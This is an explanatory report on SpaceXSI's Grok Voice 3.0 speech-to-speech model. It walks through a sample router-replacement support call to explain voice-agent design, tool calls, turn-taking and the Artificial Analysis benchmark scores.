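# Grok Voice 3.0 and the Artificial Analysis Speech to Speech Index

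## The release and the terms needed to follow it

Grok Voice 3.0 is an AI model that holds spoken conversations. It takes in speech as audio and replies in audio, and a business can connect it to its customer records so that it handles support calls from start to finish. SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, released this third version on 14 October 2026. The first version came out on 23 April 2026, when the company was still called xAI, and *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (xAI, 2026) already recommended it for customer support and sales.

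Grok Voice 3.0 is intended for businesses that run voice agents, which are programs that talk to customers in place of a human agent. Riley (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google...*, describes a pitch to companies that handle support and sales calls. These companies reach the model through the Voice Agent API, a programming interface that lets their software send audio to the model and receive audio back. SpaceXSI also has a Voice Agent Builder for creating agents. Any agent set to "grok-voice-latest", a label for the newest version, switched to the new version automatically.

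Grok Voice also powers millions of conversations a day across Musk's own companies Tesla and SpaceX, according to SpaceXSI's release announcement, *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). Most of what is known about its use at Tesla comes from press reports of the launch. 杨 (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0* that drivers check their calendars and answer email by voice through the Connectors feature, while longer errands, like ordering coffee or booking dinner, go through Grok Bot, another SpaceXSI product. Grok Bot's voice mode also runs on Grok Voice 3.0. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, uses Grok Voice to answer customer calls.

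### Three names for one company

The company has had three names in 2026, and documents about its voice models use all of them. It began the year as xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. On 2 February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it had bought xAI, in a deal that Fortune (2026) described as a step before a very large initial public offering. The company kept the name xAI for five months after the purchase, so the April announcement of the first voice model still uses it.

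xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to TechNews' *xAI 更名 SpaceXAI，馬斯克瞄準太空 AI 算力市場* (2026). Moon (2026) reported the change the next day in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October a user on X asked Musk about renaming the unit SpaceXSI, and Musk agreed. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the decision to President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Musk gave no timetable, but the Grok Voice 3.0 announcement ten days later used the name SpaceXSI. 杨, writing on 15 October, still used SpaceXAI.

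SpaceXSI has also dropped "Think Fast" from the models' names. The first two launched as Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 and Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0.

### One support call, two designs

Suppose a customer calls their internet provider because their router has been dead since Tuesday. They want a new one and some money back. When the agent asks for an account number, the customer gets a digit wrong and corrects it halfway through the agent's reply. The agent has to end up with the right number, find the account, check the equipment, order a replacement and credit the lost days, without leaving the customer waiting in silence. 杨 lists similar jobs for a single agent built on Grok Voice 3.0: verifying the customer's identity, troubleshooting hardware, issuing refunds and sending out replacement devices.

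A cascaded system handles the call with a chain of separate programs. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a paper on testing customer-service voice agents, describes the typical chain as three models. A speech-to-text model transcribes the caller. A large language model, the kind of AI behind text chatbots, works out what to do and say. A text-to-speech model then reads the answer aloud. In the router call, the language model never receives the customer's voice and works only from text such as "my router's been dead since Tuesday".

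A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without separate programs for transcription and voice synthesis. It can still keep track of the conversation and make requests to other software, as OpenAI notes in a developer guide to its own models of this type. A caller might not be able to tell whether a system uses one speech-to-speech model or separate programs. The choice matters more to the business running the line, because the two designs differ in delay, in how much of the caller's tone they preserve, and in how easily someone can diagnose problems afterwards.

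**Delay** adds up in a cascade because the transcriber has to finalize the customer's words, the language model has to write a reply, and the synthesizer has to start speaking. *Voice Agents* (2026), a paper on the design of these systems, notes that parts of a cascade can run in parallel, and that a single model avoids the handoffs but still needs time to generate its answer. LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* credited the single-model design of an earlier Grok voice model with replies in under 700 milliseconds. This is a vendor's figure, since LiveKit makes software for building voice agents and was promoting a joint product. *X-Talk* (2025) describes a cascade that, with a good deal of optimization, also answers in less than a second.

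Ordinary speech-to-speech systems have scored much higher than ordinary cascades on turn-taking, which is roughly whether the agent speaks when it should and keeps quiet when it shouldn't. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents published in May, speech-to-speech systems averaged 0.82 to 0.83 on this measure, while cascades averaged between 0.28 and 0.58. There was no comparable split on conciseness or the progress of the conversation. Only four systems were unbeaten on the combination of accuracy and caller experience, and two of those were cascades. These results predate Grok Voice 3.0 by five months, a long time in this market, but they explain why a company selling a speech-to-speech model would talk so much about timing.

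Measured delay also depends on where it is measured. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), from the freight company Freight Technologies, compared two cascades with GPT-Live, OpenAI's conversational speech model. A program played the same 47 recordings to every agent over 77 simulated calls each, and the researchers timed the replies from the listener's side. GPT-Live began answering 800 milliseconds after the caller's line ended, according to its own timestamps. The listener waited well over a second longer, mostly because the audio had to travel through OpenAI's service and back.

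**Tone of voice.** A transcript of the router call includes the customer's words but not the sigh before them. A speech-to-speech model can keep such cues because it doesn't have to convert the audio to text first. According to LiveKit, the earlier Grok model could also produce them by laughing, whispering and sighing. *Voice Agents* cautions that keeping the acoustic information does not guarantee that the model will use it correctly. It may still answer an audibly annoyed customer cheerfully.

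A cascade is easier to inspect than a centralized model. Suppose the agent sends the new router to the wrong account. The provider can read the cascade's transcript and see whether the transcriber got a digit wrong or the language model mishandled a correct number. It can also put a check between the stages, such as a rule that blocks any refund above a set amount before the agent promises it aloud. *Voice Agents* finds that centralized models have fewer places to inspect or check their work unless developers build in ways to observe them.

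OpenAI sells access to both designs, and another of its developer guides, *Voice agents*, recommends the chained one as "often the better fit for support flows". SpaceXSI is targeting the market for support calls. The recommendation means that a buyer gives something up for the quicker and more natural conversation of a speech-to-speech model, though it doesn't show that such a model is the wrong choice for support calls.

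The distinction between the designs is also not always clear. OpenAI offers a third option, GPT-Live, in which one model keeps the conversation going while a separate backend does the reasoning. In the tests behind the October ranking, that backend was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, so one of Grok Voice 3.0's main rivals on a speech-to-speech ranking is a pair of models.

### Interruptions and actions

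A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, as people do on the phone. A walkie-talkie can't, so one person has to finish before the other can start.

The difference matters when the customer corrects the account number. The agent is reading back "four, four, seven" and the customer cuts in with "no, nine", which developers call barge-in. An agent that can't take in speech while it is talking will carry on with the wrong number, and the customer will have to start again. But the agent shouldn't stop at every sound either, because people say "mm-hm" and "right" while they listen. These sounds, called backchannels, usually mean "go on". The agent therefore has to tell corrections from backchannels while it is still talking. The freight researchers concluded that a cascade needs specific safeguards for backchannels and for spoken amounts of money.

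So far the agent has only talked, and talk doesn't replace a router. For that it needs tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. In the example it might look like this:

`order_replacement(account="4492071", item="router")`

The provider's software carries out or refuses the request and sends back a result. The model then uses the result in its next sentence to the customer, perhaps to give a delivery date. The router call needs at least four such requests: one to find the account, one to test the equipment, one to order the replacement and one to credit the bill. In April xAI singled out "precise data entry and high-volume tool calling" as strengths of the first Grok Voice. The two go together because a correctly formed request with one wrong digit can send the router to the wrong person.

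An agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an ordering system that is slow or down, or a lack of permission to give refunds. *Voice Agents* says these problems may matter at least as much as the accuracy of the tool call. A score from a test whose simulated tools work smoothly won't reflect them.

### The ranking and the claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers apply in the same way to several models to compare them. For some abilities, testers can simply play the model recorded questions that each have one right answer and count how many it gets right. A support call is harder to score. *VAmoS Bench* argues that because the business is paying for a resolved call, a test has to examine both the conversation and the record of what the agent did. Otherwise an agent could pass by apologizing and promising a new router, even if it never placed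 the order.

Artificial Analysis is an independent firm that tests AI models and publishes rankings. Its Speech to Speech Index draws on reasoning tests, success at completing tasks, and votes from people who compare two models without knowing which is which.

In its announcement, SpaceXSI makes three main claims: that Grok Voice 3.0 ranks first on this index, that its latency (the wait before it answers) is "class-leading" at under one second, and that it costs less than competitors' frontier models (the most capable ones available). The price per minute is unchanged from Grok Voice 2.0. The company also claims a record for resolving customer support calls.

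These were the index scores in the announcement of 14 October 2026:

| Model | Company | Speech to Speech Index |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | SpaceXSI | 86.9 |
| GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Google | 82.6 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | SpaceXSI | 81.3 |

Each score is the equally weighted average of four results. Grok Voice 3.0 led OpenAI by 3.7 points and its predecessor by 5.6. It held first place for about two weeks, until another model, Phonic 1, narrowly passed it on 29 October with a score of 87.1.

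## How the model handles a phone call

The example is again the call about the dead router, with Starlink as the internet provider. The steps below follow the main developer guide, xAI's *Speech to Speech*. SpaceXSI still publishes the guide at its old xAI address and updated it on 15 October 2026, the day after the release. Starlink's own setup may differ in detail.

### Connecting the call

The call begins on the ordinary telephone network, and Starlink's carrier passes it to SpaceXSI over SIP, the standard protocol for setting up phone calls on the internet. SpaceXSI then sends Starlink's server a signed message with the caller's number and an identifier for the call, according to its guide to telephone lines, *SIP Phone Calls*. The server checks the signature and uses the identifier to open a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so either side can send data at any time. If the server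 is down when the message arrives, no agent joins the call.

Once the connection is open, the server sends the agent's settings, which include its written instructions, its voice and the list of tools it may use. Then it signals the model to start talking.

Many companies tell callers at this point that they record calls. The service can read out a fixed message like this without involving the model, and the company can make the message uninterruptible. In that case, the service discards everything the caller says until the message ends. A customer who talks about the router during the notice will have to repeat it afterwards. The missing words would be in the carrier's recording but not in the agent's transcript.

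The connection can also drop during a call. By default, this erases the conversation history, so a customer who has already given an account number and completed an equipment test has to start over. A company can prevent this by turning on session resumption, which saves the transcript, tool calls and tool results, and restores them when the connection reopens. The saved history expires after 30 minutes without activity. It doesn't include the caller's audio, so when an angry customer's call resumes, the agent can judge their earlier mood only from the words.

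### Deciding when the caller has finished

The caller's audio arrives as a continuous stream, so the system has to detect when a turn has ended. Companies usually leave this to SpaceXSI's voice activity detection, software that separates speech from silence and background noise. The developer guide lists no setting for how long a silence must last before the agent replies, but the company's separate transcription service waits for 400 milliseconds by default, according to xAI's API reference, *Voice*. Developers using that service can also turn on a model that estimates how likely it is that the speaker has finished and waits longer when the likelihood is low.

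A customer reading a serial number off a router will pause between groups of digits. If the system mistakes a pause for the end of the customer's turn, the agent replies before the customer has finished. Their voices would overlap, and the tool call would be missing digits. If the system waits too long, there is silence after every sentence, and some customers will think the call has dropped.

The opposite problem is a silent caller, such as a customer who goes to look for the router when the agent asks for its serial number. A company can set an idle timeout, after which the agent speaks again. The timer restarts after each of the agent's replies until the caller says something. With a five-second timeout, a customer who needs a minute to find the router could hear "Are you still there?" eight or nine times.

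### Getting names and numbers right

The agent has to find the right account before it can do anything about the router. Traditional phone audio makes this harder because it has 8,000 samples per second, a third of the service's default of 24,000, and loses the high frequencies that help people tell "f" from "s". A company can supply up to 100 key terms, such as product names, to guide the transcription. The company can change the list during the call, so it could add the customer's surname and street once the agent has found the account.

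SpaceXSI says its models are good at transcribing the details callers give. For version 2.0, it compared transcriptions of thousands of short phrases in 24 languages. xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0* reports results 1.5 to 2 times better than those of two dedicated transcription products, Deepgram Nova 3 and ElevenLabs Scribe v2, and about ten times better in noisy settings. The company ran these tests itself, though short phrases are a fair match for what people say when they give their details.

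In a worked example from the April announcement of version 1.0, a customer corrects an address while speaking, and the model extracts the one they meant. It sends that address to a lookup tool, then reads back the standardized version that the tool returns. The lookup will catch an address that doesn't exist, but it won't catch an error that produces another real address. For example, "sixteen" and "sixty" sound much alike on the phone, and 16 Elm Street and 60 Elm Street may both be real houses. Account numbers have the same problem. The read-back gives the customer a chance to correct these errors.

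xAI's *Prompting Guide*, which dates from August, before version 3.0, advises developers to specify in the instructions how the agent should read back a sequence. The agent should say each character separately, keep the order the caller gave and ask for confirmation. If the caller corrects it, the agent should read back the whole corrected sequence before going on. So when the customer cuts in with "no, nine", the agent should say "four, four, nine, two, zero, seven, one" and wait for a yes. Without these instructions, the read-back depends on the model's default behavior.

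Callers can also type the number on their keypad, which avoids mishearing. The service collects the digits and passes them to the model as text when the caller presses the pound key, starts speaking or stops typing for 2.5 seconds. A caller who pauses that long partway through may therefore send the number in two pieces. The service reports every keypress to the company's software, so this fault would be easy to trace.

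### Reasoning while speaking

Once the account number is confirmed, the agent has to work out what to do and look up the account. A person in a call center fills this time with "let me just pull that up for you", and Grok Voice does something similar. SpaceXSI says that its models reason while they speak, so the reasoning does not delay the first word.

In April, xAI described version 1.0 of Grok Voice as reasoning in the background with no added delay. The announcement of version 2.0 presents this as a distinctive feature of the Grok Voice models. Version 2.0 made the reasoning shorter, with a typical reply using 40% as many reasoning tokens as before. These tokens are units of text that the model generates for its own use and doesn't say aloud. xAI says that, as a result, tool calls in real use usually run before the agent finishes its first sentence.

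Suppose the agent's first sentence lasts *s* seconds, the model sends its tool call *r* seconds after it starts speaking, and the tool takes *t* seconds to return a result. Leaving aside the time the model needs to begin its next sentence, the customer hears a silence of

max(0, *r* + *t* − *s*) seconds.

If the agent says "I'm checking your account now", which takes about two seconds, and the model sends the request half a second into it, a one-second lookup finishes before the agent stops talking, and the customer notices no wait. A four-second lookup leaves a gap of two and a half seconds. Shorter reasoning reduces *r* but doesn't speed up a slow customer database, so the prompting guide also suggests giving the agent a short line to say before each tool call.

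The timing also depends on the company's software. When a reply includes a tool call, the service sends the call after all of the reply's audio. The audio arrives faster than it plays, so the software can run the tool while the customer is still listening. If it then requests the next reply as soon as it has the result, the agent starts speaking again before the first reply has finished playing. xAI advises developers to return the result immediately but wait for the first reply to finish playing before requesting the next one.

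Talking before the reasoning is complete carries its own risk. The model can safely say "I'm checking your account now," but if it says "Yes, that's covered" and then works out that the warranty has expired, a recording would show it contradicting itself within a single reply. The company's descriptions also aren't entirely consistent. The April announcement says that the model reasons through edge cases before it responds, as well as in the background, but doesn't explain how the model chooses between the two.

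### Taking action

The router call needs only a few tools, but a real deployment has many more available. Starlink's agent had 28 in April.

Some of these tools run on SpaceXSI's side, including web search and any tools Starlink connects through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. Custom functions run in Starlink's own code, where Starlink can enforce its rules. For example, the code can block any credit above a set amount, whatever the agent has told the customer.

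The model may request several functions at once, such as an equipment test and a check for local outages. The software has to return every result before asking for the next reply. Otherwise, the model answers from incomplete information and may order a router for a customer whose whole street is offline.

OpenAI's guide to testing its GPT-Live voice agents lists further ways a call can fail, most of which apply to any voice agent. An echo on the line can lead the agent to act twice on one request, which would show as two orders in the database. The agent can also confirm an action before the tool has succeeded. If the tool then fails, only the order system would show that no router is on its way.

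### Being interrupted

SpaceXSI's voice activity detection also lets callers interrupt the agent. An interruption stops the agent's speech, but it doesn't by itself stop a function that is already running on Starlink's server. If the customer says "wait, I've moved" while the agent is announcing the replacement, the order may already have been placed with the old address.

The prompting guide divides tools by the harm they can do. The agent should run lookups without asking, because an unnecessary lookup does no harm, but it should always get the customer's confirmation before a refund, booking or cancellation. This makes the call a little longer but gives the customer a last chance to object before the agent acts.

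### Handing over to a person

The prompting guide tells developers to have the agent transfer a call to a human if the caller asks for one or is very unhappy, if two tool attempts on the same task fail, or if three turns in a row contain no usable input. The agent says that it is connecting the caller to a specialist, and the company's software sends SpaceXSI a request to transfer the call.

The caller hears a dial tone until the transfer succeeds or fails. If the receiving phone system rejects the call, the caller stays on the line with the agent, which can keep talking. SpaceXSI doesn't tell the model why the transfer failed, so the company using the agent needs software that reads the error and passes it to the model. Otherwise, the agent can't explain why the caller didn't reach the promised specialist.

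When the service transfers a call, it doesn't attach custom SIP headers, which are one common way to send along a case number. Unless Starlink passes the details to its staff another way, the customer will have to repeat the account number, which can be annoying even when the transfer succeeds.

### What changed between versions

| Version | Date | Main changes the company reported |
|---|---|---|
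| Grok Voice 1.0 | Released 23 April 2026 | Background reasoning, handling of spoken corrections, heavy use of tools |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | Default from 5 August 2026 | Less reasoning per reply, better transcription in noise, shorter sentences, one question at a time |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | Released 14 October 2026 | Higher test scores, with the same interface and price |

The model's behavior changed most clearly in version 2.0. The company used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to push the model toward patterns found in human conversation. Most of the improvement in turn-taking came with this version, which raised the score on Full Duplex Bench from 77.8% to 95.1%. Version 3.0 scored 97.0%.

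SpaceXSI has said much less about how it made 3.0, and has not disclosed the model's architecture, size or training data. The developer guide covers configuration and contains no safety test results. A developer can switch from 2.0 by changing the model's name, since the connection, settings and messages are the same.

It is unclear how far Grok Voice 3.0 fits the strict definition of a speech-to-speech model. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), the announcement that opened the service to developers, describes components that xAI trained itself: a voice activity detector, a tokenizer (which cuts data into units a model can process) and audio models. LiveKit said at the time that a single model handled speech in both directions. But the current developer guide mentions a text-to-speech step. Developers can list words for the service to respell "before text-to-speech", so that the agent pronounces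 a brand name correctly while the transcript keeps the normal spelling. The same voices work in xAI's standalone text-to-speech product.

The prompting guide also tells developers that their instructions control the agent's words and not the sound of its voice, and that they should leave out requests about emotion or speaking rate. In December 2025, developers could still ask for a whisper or a sigh. All this would make sense if the model now wrote text for a separate speech generator to read aloud, or if "text-to-speech" were simply the company's name for the last stage of one model. The difference may be slight for a caller, but a company that chose the model because it keeps the tone of a conversation may want to ask which is true.

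### Two rival designs

OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, released in July, openly divides the work between a voice model and a backend. The voice model delegates any request that needs more thought or a tool, and can keep talking while it waits for the result. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) describes this as a way to route spoken questions to the company's best models. Willison's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) notes that the backend at launch was GPT-5.5. Developers can now choose the backend, and OpenAI suggests starting with GPT-6 Luna and trying GPT-6 Sol for harder tasks. The version in the October ranking used GPT-6 Astra.

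In the router call, GPT-Live-1 would say it was looking into the problem, and the backend would find the account and run the equipment test. Starlink could replace the backend with a stronger model and keep the same voice. It could also run the backend itself and check each result before the customer heard it. As SpaceXSI describes it, Grok Voice does the reasoning and the talking together, so it has no handoff where Starlink could check the results.

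The handoff can also go wrong. If Starlink ran its own backend, the voice model would alert it to a task without specifying what it was. Starlink's software would have to work that out from the transcript, including any corrections the customer had made. Speech and backend work also run independently, so interrupting the voice doesn't cancel the task. The voice model could confirm a customer's new delivery address while the backend continued with the old one.

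Developers can combine the two designs. The prompting guide for Grok Voice includes instructions for a setup in which a stronger text model generates the answer and Grok speaks a short version of it.

Phonic 1, which overtook Grok Voice 3.0 at the end of October, saves time by starting tool calls before the caller has finished speaking, whereas Grok Voice runs a lookup while speaking the first sentence of its reply. If a customer gives Phonic 1 the account number and then spends five seconds describing the lights on the router, the account details could be ready when the customer stops speaking.

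When the system starts a task early, the caller may still change their mind. This matters little for a lookup, because the system can discard the result and try again, but a refund or an order is much harder to reverse. Phonic also treats read-backs differently. By default, its agent spells out a detail only when confirming something easy to mishear, and a company that wants every email address confirmed has to say so in the instructions. This makes calls quicker but relies more on the model's judgment about what it might have misheard.

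### The automatic upgrade

A company that connects to Grok Voice can name a fixed version, such as "grok-voice-3.0", or use the alias "grok-voice-latest". The alias once pointed to version 1.0, according to *xAI Voice Agent (Realtime API)*, a guide from LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models. The alias moved to 2.0 on 5 August and to 3.0 on 14 October, so agents using it ran on three different models in under three months.

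This is convenient for a company that wants the newest model and has little to lose from unexpected behavior, but less so for one that spent September checking that its agent never promised a refund it couldn't give. That company tested version 2.0, and from 14 October its customers were talking to 3.0. The new model may well follow the refund rules better, but the September tests aren't evidence of that. xAI warns in its prompting guide that small changes in wording often produce large differences in behavior, and changing the model while keeping the same wording could plausibly do so too.

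The company's developer guide recommends the alias for new projects, so that they keep up with the current model, but a fixed version in production, for stability. Some companies may be using the alias without having chosen it, because the service defaults to it when a developer doesn't name a model. Others connect through an intermediary such as Cloudflare, whose example in *Grok Voice* uses the alias.

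Fixing the version delays the move to a newer model, though perhaps not for long. On 25 July the documentation still listed 1.0 as the flagship, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's pages. By 15 October, 1.0 was no longer on the list of models, and SpaceXSI had marked 2.0 as deprecated, meaning developers should move off it. The guide gives no date for switching 2.0 off.

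When a call comes in over SIP, the service ignores any model name in the connection address because it has already tied the session to that call. The telephone guide doesn't show another place to set the version, so a company that takes calls this way would need to ask SpaceXSI which model is answering and whether it can keep that model.

A company can test a new version on its own calls. OpenAI's testing guide describes a method that would also work for Grok Voice. The company starts with single requests in a synthetic voice, then uses recordings of real callers, and finally runs whole conversations with a simulated customer. At each stage, it checks what the agent said, its tool calls and the final state of the account. It has to run every test several times because a voice model can handle the same call differently on each attempt.

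## Tests of spoken reasoning and turn-taking

Two of the tests on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard use prepared recordings instead of whole support calls. Big Bench Audio measures how well a model answers spoken reasoning questions, and Full Duplex Bench measures whether it speaks and stays quiet at the right moments. Grok Voice 3.0 scored 98.5% on Big Bench Audio and 97.0% on Full Duplex Bench. Many other models also score close to the maximum.

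### Spoken logic puzzles

Big Bench Audio has 1,000 recorded questions, which Artificial Analysis adapted from a set of written reasoning problems called Big Bench Hard. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* divides them into four categories of 250 questions each:

- Formal fallacies: does a conclusion follow from the premises?
- Navigate: does a series of steps and turns lead back to the starting point?
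- Object counting: how many fruits, for example, are in a list of possessions?
- Web of lies: does the last person in a chain of accusations tell the truth?

In one web-of-lies question, Leda tells the truth and Alexis says that Leda lies. Sal says that Alexis lies, Phoebe says that Sal tells the truth, and Gwenn says that Phoebe tells the truth. Does Gwenn tell the truth? Alexis is wrong about Leda, so Alexis lies. Sal, Phoebe and Gwenn therefore all tell the truth, and the answer is yes. A model that misjudges Alexis will also misjudge the other three.

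The recordings use 23 synthetic voices. To catch mispronounced questions, Artificial Analysis transcribed the audio, measured how much each transcript differed from the written text, and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) explains that the aim was to find out whether models reason less well in speech than in text. At the time they did. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 92% of the questions right in text, but its speech-to-speech version got only 66%. A cascaded system built around GPT-4o scored almost as well as GPT-4o did in text, so a company that cared about reasoning had good reason to use one.

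### How the judge marks an answer

The model hears a question and answers aloud. In the original procedure, a transcription program turned the answer into text, and a second AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the text with the official answer and marked it correct or incorrect. Claude accepted "seven" for "7" and ignored misspelled names, since the transcription program might well write "Lida" for "Leda". Tone of voice did not affect the mark because Claude received only the text.

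Artificial Analysis has changed the scoring twice this year. Until March 2026, it left out questions that a model failed to answer, so a model that answered 900 questions and got 855 right would have scored 95%. Since March, the score has been the percentage of all 1,000 questions answered correctly, which would give the same model 85.5%. The new rule suits phone calls better, because an agent that doesn't answer has failed the caller. Artificial Analysis also replaced the judge with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

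In May, Artificial Analysis updated the judge and the grading software to recognize a correct final answer even when the model has discussed wrong ones first. Under the 2024 instructions, the judge assessed the first answer if a reply contradicted itself. If a model said, "It looks as if Gwenn is lying, but Alexis was wrong about Leda, so Gwenn tells the truth," the judge could have marked it wrong because of the first clause. The new approach tests reasoning more fairly, although customers may dislike hearing the wrong answers first.

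### A crowded top

These were the scores in mid-November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

| Model | Company | Big Bench Audio | Full Duplex Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | StepFun | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | Alibaba | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Phonic 1 | Phonic | 98.9% | No score |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | ElevenLabs | 98.8% | 94.1% |
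| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | Alibaba | 98.7% | No score |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | SpaceXSI | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Google | 97.7% | 91.9% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | SpaceXSI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | SpaceXSI | 97.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | OpenAI | 90.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol) | OpenAI | 89.0% | 97.3% |

Five models scored higher than Grok Voice 3.0 on the puzzles. By early December, Artificial Analysis had found seven that did. Ant Group's Ming-3.0-audio-flash was first at 99.8%, and the new Phonic 1.1 scored 99.5%. Some of these models would be awkward to use on the phone because they are slow to respond. StepAudio 3 took almost nine seconds to start answering.

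Grok Voice 3.0 got about 15 of the 1,000 questions wrong, Ming got 2, and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking got 23. A different selection of 1,000 questions could move a score at this level by three-quarters of a percentage point or more in either direction, so Grok's eight-question lead over Gemini is weak evidence that it reasons better. Its 14-question improvement since version 1.0 is also weak evidence of better reasoning.

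Grok's lead over GPT-Live-1 is 84 questions, too many to be explained by chance. The lead is odd because GPT-Live-1 used GPT-6 Astra as its backend, and these puzzles are easy for Astra. The voice model may have answered some questions itself instead of delegating them, or made mistakes when passing them on. Either way, the problem would be in the voice model or the handoff, and a stronger backend wouldn't necessarily fix it. Replacing Sol with Astra as the backend raised the score by only about a point.

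When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in June, it described Big Bench Audio scores as "tightly clustered at the top" and said that tests of turn-taking and simulated support calls separated the best models. By mid-November, 14 of the 44 models tested had scored above 95% on Big Bench Audio, which still makes up a quarter of the index.

Flawed questions can also make the last few points of a score less meaningful. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 600 written questions from three related logic sets, two of which were object counting and navigate. They found contradictions, ambiguities or similar faults in nine of them (1.5%), the same share that Grok Voice 3.0 got wrong. Another model got 99.8%, so very few of the spoken questions can be unanswerable, and flawed questions can't explain all of Grok's errors.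 Vendrow and colleagues also found that models still make genuine mistakes on tests regarded as solved, and that developers have little reason to fix them once attention moves to harder tests.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) is a harder successor to the written set. When it came out, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. Those figures are almost two years old, and current models would presumably do far better, but a spoken version might still separate the leading voice models more clearly than the present questions do.

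### Puzzles and support calls

Some of the puzzles resemble parts of a support call. If a customer's internet failed on Tuesday, came back on Thursday and failed again on Friday, working out which days to credit is a bit like counting fruit. Deciding whether a warranty covers a router damaged by a dog means applying premises to a case.

But a Big Bench Audio puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, while the customer may not mention the dog. The agent has to ask the right question, find the warranty terms and then order the router, and the benchmark tests none of these steps. Each question also stands alone, so a model never has to remember something the caller said five minutes earlier.

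Many of the same models also took τ-Voice, which tests whether they can resolve simulated customer-service calls, so the leaderboard allows a rough check on how much the puzzles predict. In mid-November, Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scored 99.2% on the puzzles and resolved 54.6% of the calls, while GPT-Live-1 with Astra scored 90.1% on the puzzles and resolved 74.5% of the calls, slightly more than Grok Voice 3.0. The larger of ElevenLabs' two models beat the smaller by 23 points on the puzzles, 98.8% to 75.9%, but by less than one point on the calls.

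Very low scores may be more informative. Of the models that took both tests, three scored under 70% on the Big Bench Audio puzzles, and each resolved fewer than a quarter of the τ-Voice calls. A poor result on Big Bench Audio is therefore a reason for a buyer to be wary. A score of 98.5% mostly means the model has passed a test that its serious competitors have also passed.

### Knowing when to speak

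Full Duplex Bench is an academic benchmark that tests timing in conversation. Artificial Analysis uses parts of two versions. It reports measures of pauses and turn-taking from the original, and of interruptions and listening sounds from version 1.5.

*Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model interrupts when a speaker pauses mid-turn, as when a customer says, "It's the white one with the, um," and the agent starts explaining how to reset a black one. The test uses 216 samples from recordings of unscripted conversations between people, in which the speaker pauses for between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds and then carries on. It also uses 137 samples made with synthetic speech. The model fails if it takes over during the pause, but it may stay silent or make a brief listening sound.

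The turn-taking measure covers the opposite mistake, where the customer asks when the new router will arrive and the agent says nothing. The researchers used 119 samples from the same recordings, choosing exchanges where the people had replied to each other within 0.4 seconds so that the end of the turn was clear. They then added five seconds of silence for the model to reply in.

A model can do well on one of these measures by doing badly on the other. One that never spoke would handle every pause perfectly but miss every turn. Moshi, an early research model, usually spoke whether or not the other person had finished. On the recorded conversations, it took over in 98% of the pauses and at 94% of the ends of turns. Google's Gemini Live took over less often, but still in 31% of the pauses, and it missed about a third of its turns.

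While an agent is explaining how to restart a router, a customer may interrupt to say, "I've already done that, can you just send a new one?", and the agent may move on to step two anyway. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 200 such interruptions, made with synthetic speech in the same voice as the caller's first request. GPT-4o reads a transcript of what the model says next and judges whether it responded to the interruption, resumed its earlier speech, expressed confusion, or said something irrelevant or nothing at all. Only responding to the interruption counts as correct.

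When a customer makes a listening sound, the agent should resume speaking. An agent gets this wrong if, for example, it is reading out the delivery address, the customer says "mm-hmm", and it stops to ask what the customer needs. The researchers synthesized 99 of these sounds, including "yeah" and "right".

The five models in the version 1.5 paper struggled to both respond to interruptions and resume speaking after listening sounds such as "mm-hmm". OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime responded to 78% of interruptions but resumed after only 70% of listening sounds. Amazon's Nova Sonic resumed after 98% of listening sounds but responded to only 24% of interruptions. Its high score on listening sounds seems to reflect a tendency to ignore user speech in general, since it ignored most interruptions too.

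### Grok's turn-taking scores

Grok Voice's score rose enough with version 2.0 that a regular caller might notice. Version 1.0 failed roughly one sample in five, version 2.0 one in twenty, and version 3.0 about one in thirty-three.

In its announcement, SpaceXSI compared the new model with GPT-Live-1 at 94.9% and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking at 91.9%. Both figures match the leaderboard, but other versions of both models scored higher. GPT-Live-1 with Sol as its backend scored 97.3%, slightly above Grok, and the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1%. Grok Voice 3.0 was fourth overall in mid-November and fifth in early December, after LingX-Live-1 joined the leaderboard at 98.8%.

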